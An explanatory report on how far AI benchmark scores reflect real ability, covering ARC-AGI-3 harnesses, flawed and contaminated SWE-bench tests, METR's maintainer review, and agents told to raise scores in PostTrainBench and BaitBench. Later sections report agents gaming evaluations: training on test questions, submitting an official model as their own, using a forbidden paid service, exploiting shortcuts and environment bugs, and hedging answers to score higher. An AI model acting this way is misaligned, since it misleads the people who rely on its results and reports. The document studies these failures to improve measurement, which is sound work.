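| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

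The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra without reasoning on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. On the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

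The Provider Adapter gives a different kind of help from the Duke harness. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its ordinary products, and neither feature contains any strategy for these games. Human players also remember why they made their last move. The 99.9% is therefore the better estimate of what Astra can do when used as OpenAI intends.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, because they all get the same interface. But it also tests note-taking, which is a useful skill but a different one from working out the rules of a game. Astra recorded objects, coordinates and plans in its own shorthand, which may explain part of its lead over earlier models.

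Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With their developer's own features, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 99.9%, although Sol's figure is for the public games, which are easier. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting both of Astra's scores in late October.

### General ability or preparation for a known format

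Memorization is unlikely to explain these scores, because the semi-private games differ from the public ones. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It can evidently learn new games of this kind in as few actions as people do, or fewer. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

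How Astra became so good at these games is less clear. ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization", though not proof of human-level general intelligence, and it credited Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 wrote games down in algebraic notation, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. Astra did something similar, and when researchers gave it a way to run code, it wrote programs to search for solutions. These methods would be useful well beyond the games, but a model could also have learned them by practicing on thousands of similar games, so Astra's use of them does not show how it became so good.

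Developers had a reason to prepare for ARC-AGI, since by the end of 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all reported scores on it when releasing models. They also had an opportunity, because ARC Prize had shown the new format in July 2025 with three public games. The Decoder notes that development of Opus 5, unlike that of earlier models, began after the full benchmark was public, and that Anthropic has not explained the gain. Targeted training was therefore possible, but these facts do not show that it happened.

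Some evidence of preparation comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and the rival model Kimi K3. It improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same genre. The difference between the two games could also be chance, and no one can tell from Witness what data Anthropic used.

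The ARC-AGI-3 score alone cannot show which of the two readings is right. In Chollet's formula, practice before the test counts as prior knowledge, so if two systems have the same skill, the one that practiced more is rated less intelligent. The benchmark counts only the actions a model takes during the game, so a model that had practiced on a million invented games would get the same score as one that had never seen a game, if both needed the same number of actions.

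Both readings may be partly right, because practice on puzzles can carry over to other work. Liu and colleagues found that training on Sokoban helped a model in a simulated science laboratory. But if the contingent explanation of the general factor is correct, developers may have made models better at puzzle games without improving them much at anything else.

### Evidence that could decide between them

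The most direct test would give finished models a format announced only after their training. The move from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 came close. The best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2's grids in late 2025, and a few months later no leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3's games, which suggests that much of the skill with grids did not carry over. But ARC Prize designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so the design partly explains the sharp drop, as it did with BBH. The discarded reasoning lowered the scores further. A fairer test would choose new tasks without first checking which ones models fail.

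Researchers could also train older open models on the same large collection of invented games, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions. If the older models then nearly caught up with the newer ones on private games, practice would explain most of the gap. Developers could do the opposite and train a copy of a new model without any puzzle games. If it still scored well, that would be strong evidence that general ability had grown.

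Another approach is to check whether the scores predict anything outside games. Chollet recommended in 2019 that an intelligence test have a measured relationship with success at real tasks. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real problems. Researchers could ask models with similar results on ordinary benchmarks to learn unfamiliar office software by trial and error, and see whether those with higher ARC-AGI-3 scores need fewer attempts.

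## SWE-bench scores and code that maintainers accept

Programming is one of the few fields in which researchers have directly compared a benchmark score with the work it is meant to represent. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs and add features in real software projects. Scores on one version, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard part of the results that companies publish with new models. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether a score of, say, 80% means that a model can handle four out of five such requests. It showed models' code to maintainers of three of the projects.

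### From an issue to a graded task

GitHub users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer then proposes a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project's official code.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) made the tasks in *SWE-bench* from pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 90,000 and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

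In each task, the model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix. The average issue has 195 words, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code. Without seeing the tests, the model writes a patch that specifies the lines to change. Software then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set failed before the original fix and shows whether the patch solves the problem. The other set passed before the fix and shows whether the patch breaks anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

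Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model in 2023, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Some failures were due to vague issue descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI estimates that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of these 500 tasks in under an hour.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by early 2026. They depend on the harness as well as the model. Models did significantly better when Epoch AI upgraded its harness and token limits in February 2026, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

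### Patches that pass without fixing the bug

Developers write tests to check their own change, so the tests can miss errors in a different patch. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. A user who had switched off automatic evaluation tried to create the point (1, 2) and got an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not permitted, although both coordinates are real. With evaluation off, the function that extracts the imaginary part always returned a value that the program treated as true.

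The official fix makes SymPy check whether a coordinate's imaginary part is nonzero. The coding agent CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The error message disappeared and the tests passed, but users could now create points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy is meant to prevent, so someone would have to redo the fix.

Wang, Pradel and Liu examined the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developer changed. When they ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They also had a language model write new tests to compare each patch with the official one, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. A difference is not always an error, because an issue can leave details open. In a sample of 77 of these patches, they judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong.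 They estimate that weak tests raised the agents' scores by about six points.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. Its stronger tests rejected 19.78% of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The new tests may reject some good patches, so the true correction could be smaller. But regressional Goodhart predicts that the leader of a close ranking will fall in rank.

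### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject correct patches. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI found that at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

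In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required a detail of the official solution that other correct solutions might not share. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the issue, so a patch that does the same job with a different function name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered work that was not in the task description. For example, one SymPy pull request resolved three issues. The task description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

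The 59.4% applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed, which favors unfair tasks, as it probably did in BIG-Bench Hard. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500. Tests that reject correct patches are probably rarer among the other 362 tasks, since o3 passed those consistently. Some of the 362 may have tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failures would not find.

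If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, so a model at 80.9% would have almost no room to improve. But models can pass some flawed tasks if they have already learned the official solution. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` in Django, a tool for building websites, although the issue did not explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a setting in about version 4.1. The model could have learned this from later release notes, which were not available to a developer working on the original issue.

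To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns. The models were a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, all three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description. Given only one task's ID, Gemini wrote out the new rule for valid Django usernames and its line number.

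OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming ability, and it stopped reporting the score. Its examples show that models had seen some of the tasks, but it did not estimate how many points this added, so the conclusion goes further than the published evidence. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the matter, because Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But the tasks are public, so anyone can check the flawed tests it describes.

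### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Of these, 731 are public, 858 are private so researchers can check for overfitting later, and 276 come from code that Scale AI bought from start-ups. The average official solution changes 107 lines in four files. The public tasks come from projects with licenses that restrict commercial reuse, which should discourage companies from training on them but cannot prevent it.

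To stop tests from rejecting valid solutions, Deng and colleagues had people write a list of requirements for each task and, where necessary, the function names the tests use. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with this help and 8.4% without it. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions. The requirements may also make the work easier, because they explain in detail what to build. Either way, the higher score applies to well-specified requests, while many real issues are much vaguer.

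The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some of the rise probably came from different test conditions. The 23.3% matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at medium effort, with each attempt limited to 50 turns and $2. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under these limits but 41.8% in their main results, for which they mention no $2 limit. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under the limits and 42.7% in the main results. Measured from the best main result, 43.6%, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57.

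OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review classified 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Human engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and classified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, this estimate is a share of the whole public set. It could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

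Models can still pass some of the broken tasks. If all 200 had been impossible, no model could have scored above 72.6%, yet one reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The agents put these at 4.1% of the public set and the engineers at 9.4%. Counting these tasks as passable raises the maximum possible score to between 75% and 77%, still below 80.3%. The top model must therefore have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. It may have inferred what the tests required from the rest of the project's code or memorized the official solution. OpenAI had also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

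### How a score can be too high and too low

SWE-bench scores are too low when the tests reject correct patches and too high when they accept wrong ones. Both errors are common because the tests were a by-product of ordinary software development. Developers wrote them to check one particular change, which they could also discuss with their colleagues. Such tests often depend on arbitrary details of that change, such as a function's name, so they can reject a correct patch that uses a different name. They also often cover only the mistakes the developer thought of, so they can accept a patch that has other faults.

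Let t be the share of tasks that a model really solves, f the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and g the share of wrong patches that they accept. Then

score = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)g.

Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct patches (f) and pass 20% of incorrect ones (g). A model that really solves 20% of the tasks then scores 34%, and one that solves 90% scores 83%, so a real difference of 70 points shrinks to 49. A model that solves two thirds of the tasks gets the right score, although the tests misjudge about 13% of its patches.

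If the share of correct patches rejected and the share of wrong patches accepted are the same for every model, and the two add up to less than 100%, the better model still gets the higher expected score. The ranking can go wrong when these shares differ between models. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` from its training data will have fewer correct patches rejected. An agent that tends to suppress error messages instead of fixing their cause may have more wrong patches accepted.

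### What maintainers would merge

A patch can solve the problem and still be unacceptable, because maintainers have to read and update the code for years. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a task in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a function for a JavaScript library that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji that consist of several characters. The code worked correctly and passed the tests. But it was longer than necessary and did not use a helpful existing function, and Claude had not written adequate tests or documentation for it. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

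For the larger study in 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, and asked them not to reject patches for lacking tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the official human patches and accepted 68% of them, even though their projects had already merged them all. Standards may have changed since then, and reviewers can disagree about style. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

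Even after this adjustment, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The adjusted gap varied widely by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, so differences in taste do not explain the whole gap. Even when METR counted every patch that maintainers considered more than 80% complete, the models' scores were only about half as high as with the tests.

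The comparison with human patches is unfair to the models because people could usually revise their work after comments from reviewers, while each model had a single attempt. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, so the result doesn't show the best the models could do.

METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this by showing them 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. OpenAI's much higher figure for unfair tests does not contradict this, because OpenAI deliberately selected tasks on which a model struggled, and a patch that fails an overly strict test may have other faults too. But METR's sample was small and not random, and the true share of tasks with a valid failing patch could be nearly 20%.

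These models' scores were therefore mostly too high as a measure of how often they write code that a maintainer would merge. Unfair tests matter more for stronger models, because a model that solves nearly every task writes many correct patches that could fail the tests and few wrong ones that could pass.

### What higher scores still predict

Passing the tests does make a patch more useful. In METR's 2025 study of 18 tasks from two projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its runs, excluding those in which it found the official solution online. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests needed 26 more minutes of work on average, and their figures imply about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed. These are rough estimates for a small number of patches. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours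 per task.

A higher score can also help identify the better model. The 2026 study estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Time horizon, judged by tests | Time horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
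| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR cautions that these estimates are unstable, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first by both standards, and both put five of the six pairs among the four Anthropic models in the same order. GPT-5 was the main exception. It had the second-longest time horizon when judged by the tests, but tied for the shortest when judged by the maintainers. METR found that GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models' code. In this small sample, test scores were a better guide to how maintainers' judgments would rank successive models from one developer than models from different developers.

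The scores also did not reflect some of the models' progress. Claude Opus 4 produced only slightly more patches that could be merged than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious, because patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

SWE-bench Pro offers separate evidence about unfamiliar code. Deng and colleagues tested six models on the public tasks, with the $2 limit, and on the tasks from start-ups' private code.

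| Model | Public tasks | Start-ups' private code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

If the two settings of GPT-5 count as separate models, 12 of the 15 pairs of models rank in the same order on both sets of tasks. The three pairs that switch order are all less than five points apart on the public tasks. A clear lead on public code was therefore a good sign of a lead on code the models could not have seen, although tests, rather than maintainers, judged the results on both sets.

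A company that knows which model is better still doesn't know how much work it will save. In early 2025, when the best models were solving 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The newest model in METR's later study dates from September 2025, so it does not cover the models with the highest scores on SWE-bench Pro. Running those models on the 858 private tasks would show how much of the rise to 80.3% carries over to projects outside the public set.

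## Agents told to raise a benchmark score

SWE-bench measures how well a model fixes software. In some newer tests, an AI agent's task is instead to raise the score on a given benchmark. This skill matters because developers already use agents to write training code and run experiments. The tests also show what agents do when a higher benchmark score is their stated goal.

### PostTrainBench

Post-training turns a base model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this work alone. The agent receives a small base model, a benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. It has to find or create training data, write the training program and submit a trained model.

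The four base models (two Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3) have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The seven benchmarks are GSM8K, AIME 2025, GPQA, HumanEval, BFCL (calling software functions), the creative-writing part of ArenaHard, and an easier version of HealthBench, which tests medical conversations. Agents may not train on test questions, change the scoring program or fine-tune any other model. They may run the benchmark during development, so the rules allow them to use it as a selection target.

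In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma's score on HumanEval. It found a dataset of programming exercises online and wrote a filter to remove any that matched HumanEval problems. Its first training run used about 203,000 examples and ran out of time, so Claude cut the number to 20,000 and later raised it to 30,000. After more than nine hours, Gemma's score had risen from 0% to 37.3%.

The aggregate score gives each benchmark a weight proportional to

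1 / (official score − base score),

where the official score belongs to the version that the model's own developer post-trained. Closing the whole gap on any benchmark therefore adds the same number of points. Base models average 7.5% and official versions 51.1%, so the average share of the gap that an agent closes is

(agent's score − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5).

The best agent in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results, including those of its own system. That system gives the open model GLM-5.2 a library of more than 300 research papers and has it change one part of the training at a time.

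| System | Score | Share of gap closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 6% | Rank and colleagues |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 24% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% | Rank and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7% | 55% | *TrainExplorer* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | 58% | *TrainExplorer* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 66% | *TrainExplorer* |
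| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0% | 72% | *TrainExplorer* |

Much of the early progress came from teaching models to answer in the right format. About a quarter of Opus 4.6's gain came from GPQA, where the average score rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, roughly the score expected from guessing. The models Opus 4.6 trained scored five points higher than base models given worked examples, but this lead came entirely from BFCL. On the other six benchmarks combined, the base models with worked examples scored slightly higher than the models given ten hours of training.

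Newer agents have done better. The models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained beat the base models prompted with worked examples on all seven benchmarks, including GSM8K (69.5% to 45.0%) and HumanEval (64.0% to 31.5%). But they scored only 7.5% on AIME, compared with 29.2% for the official versions.

On narrow tasks, agents sometimes beat the official versions of models. One agent brought Gemma to 89% on BFCL, while Google's version scored 67%. The agent only had to prepare Gemma for one test, whereas Google needed a model that could chat, write and reason. Epoch AI describes the aggregate score as a measure of "broad post-training competence." That may be an accurate description of the agent's ability, since it has to handle 28 combinations of model and benchmark. But each combination produces a separate model specialized for one benchmark, and PostTrainBench does not test what that model has lost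 in other areas.

### Learning from stronger models

In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way to improve its score. On PostTrainBench, this appears to be distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reinforcement learning with a 4-billion-parameter model is difficult on one chip in ten hours, but anyone can download worked solutions from stronger models. According to shash42, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the benchmark's two best models at the time, used distillation in most of their runs.

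Distillation can make the small model more capable, and developers often use it to produce cheap models. A company that needs a small model for customer service could reasonably use an agent that does this well. However, PostTrainBench is meant to measure progress toward AI systems that improve AI systems. A developer with the best model has no stronger model to copy from, so an agent's skill at distillation is weak evidence that it could improve that model.

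Rank and colleagues list distillation, reinforcement learning and new techniques among the methods an agent would probably need to match the official versions. Their aggregate score does not distinguish between these methods. They could better estimate the contribution of distillation by also running a version that bans training data from models stronger than the base model. If agents' scores fell back toward 18%, most of their success would have come from distilling stronger models.

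Agents also seem slow to try other approaches. Every agent in the original tests relied mainly on training the model to imitate example answers. Some Claude agents then added reinforcement learning, Sonnet 4.6 in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. *TrainExplorer* reports that its system switched strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code, and scored 7.3 points higher with the same model. Some of that gain may come from the library, which supplies methods that human researchers had already developed.

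PostTrainBench has itself become a training target. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), Gao, Yu and colleagues built 281 similar tasks from research papers and a public testing platform. They collected frontier models' attempts at these tasks, removed those that showed cheating, bad habits or no improvement, and fine-tuned two open models on the rest. The larger model's score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above the scores of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in the same setup.

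This is training on the test task, and the agent's skill now comes partly from distillation. The 281 tasks cover ten fields, so the agent probably learned something about training models in general. But we can't tell from the score how much is due to that and how much to practice at PostTrainBench's kind of assignment.

### Broken rules and badly specified tasks

Rank and colleagues had another AI agent inspect the code from each run for violations. In an extended round of tests, the inspecting agent flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Some agents trained their models on test questions, and others wrote training examples that closely copied them. One agent that had failed to train its model submitted the official version instead.

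Opus 4.6 had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, only 1.6 points behind, had no flags, so the evidence for a link with capability is weak.

A flagged run receives the base model's score. Eight of Opus 4.6's flags were on HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs. If each flag was for a separate run, two thirds of the scores in its HumanEval average of 24.7% are base model scores, and the average is a poor measure of how well Opus 4.6 can train a model to program.

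An agent can break a rule unintentionally. The public copy of BFCL labels its test questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on them, apparently without recognizing them as test questions. In another run, the same agent acknowledged that it was not allowed to use a paid service to generate data, then used one about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the instruction was probably no longer in the model's context window.

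A task is badly specified when its instructions or scoring reward something its designers did not want. In July 2026 the company Mercor discovered that models were raising their scores on APEX-Agents, its benchmark of professional work, by hedging their answers. A client who asks for a figure does not want several possible ones. Mercor (2026) reports that a revised version no longer rewards noncommittal answers. Claude Fable 5.1 stayed in first place, but the rankings below it changed.

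If an agent breaks a rule, researchers can void the run. If the task is badly specified, they have to fix it and retest every model, because voiding one run would leave the same incentive in place. Distillation is a shortcut that PostTrainBench permits, so the resulting score is valid under its rules. To address it, researchers can change the rules or claim less for the score.

Researchers often call all of these reward hacking, but they define the term differently. Rank and colleagues include any way of raising the score other than improving the model. Their definition excludes distillation that makes the small model more capable. The next experiment uses a broader definition, which also covers agents that optimize a bad measure in good faith.

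### BaitBench

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) places optional shortcuts in three artificial machine-learning tasks. In each task, the agent receives a table of data and writes a program to predict one column from the others, and it can repeatedly check its score on a public test set. The researchers then score the final program on hidden data where the shortcut does not work.

In the first task, rows belong to entities such as users or devices, and the value to predict is

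value = part that depends on the data + offset for the entity + noise.

In the first task, the same entities appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can learn a general relationship, or it can look up each entity's average in the training data, which also captures that entity's offset. Looking up averages gives a better public score but fails on the hidden data, where all the entities are new. In the second task, the public test contains near-copies of training rows, so an agent can copy the values from those rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an agent can't reliably beat 50% without cheating and should report that there is nothing to learn.

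Seven agents each had 180 runs, with tables of 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. In half the runs, the instructions told them only to optimize the score. In the other half, the instructions also warned against invalid strategies, including using duplicated rows and overlapping entities. Both versions forbade using the public test's answers except through the scoring program. Two language models judged whether each final program amounted to reward hacking.

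| Agent | Reward hacking without the warning | Reward hacking with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Overall, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The warning lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's rate rose, but its margins of error are about ten points, so the increase could be due to chance. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did record experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

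The rates also varied by task, from 82.5% for overlapping entities and 72.5% for near-copies to 16.3% for coin flips. An average over three tasks is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents would take shortcuts in ordinary research.

The judges had to count a program as reward hacking even if ordinary optimization had led it to rely on the shortcut, so the 57.1% does not show that agents knowingly cheated in most runs. For example, a standard method that predicts each row from the most similar known rows would copy the duplicates automatically. Without the warning, an agent that used such a method had followed its instructions, so the task was badly specified. The 54.0% with the warning is closer to a rate of rule-breaking, but it can also include agents that did not notice the problem.

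In runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time, though describing it as a successful strategy counted as awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether the shortcut was valid in 34.7% of these runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.1%. Requiring agents to assess the validity of each experiment did not reduce reward hacking. The rate was 56.3% with the requirement and 55.6% without it.

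Instructions seemed to matter more in a small preliminary experiment by Prasad and colleagues. They ran PostTrainBench's HumanEval task with its usual rules and found no cheating in four runs. When they removed four rules, including the ban on training with test questions, they counted cheating in four of five. The runs used different time limits and base models, so the comparison is rough. A ban on test questions may also be easier to follow than a warning about shortcuts in the data, because an agent can easily tell whether it has loaded the test.

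### How scoring rules changed METR's estimate

Researchers must also decide how to score runs in which an agent cheated. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. Its estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats those attempts.

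| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves four without cheating, cheats on four and fails the other two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if researchers discard the attempts with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 16 hours otherwise.

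METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring how often a model will do a job as instructed, but it can underestimate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the attempts overstates the ability of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

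METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At more than 270 hours, it would be far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

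METR believes that the wording of its tasks and harness prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. If so, rewording them could change the 11.3-hour estimate even if the model and the scoring policy stayed the same.
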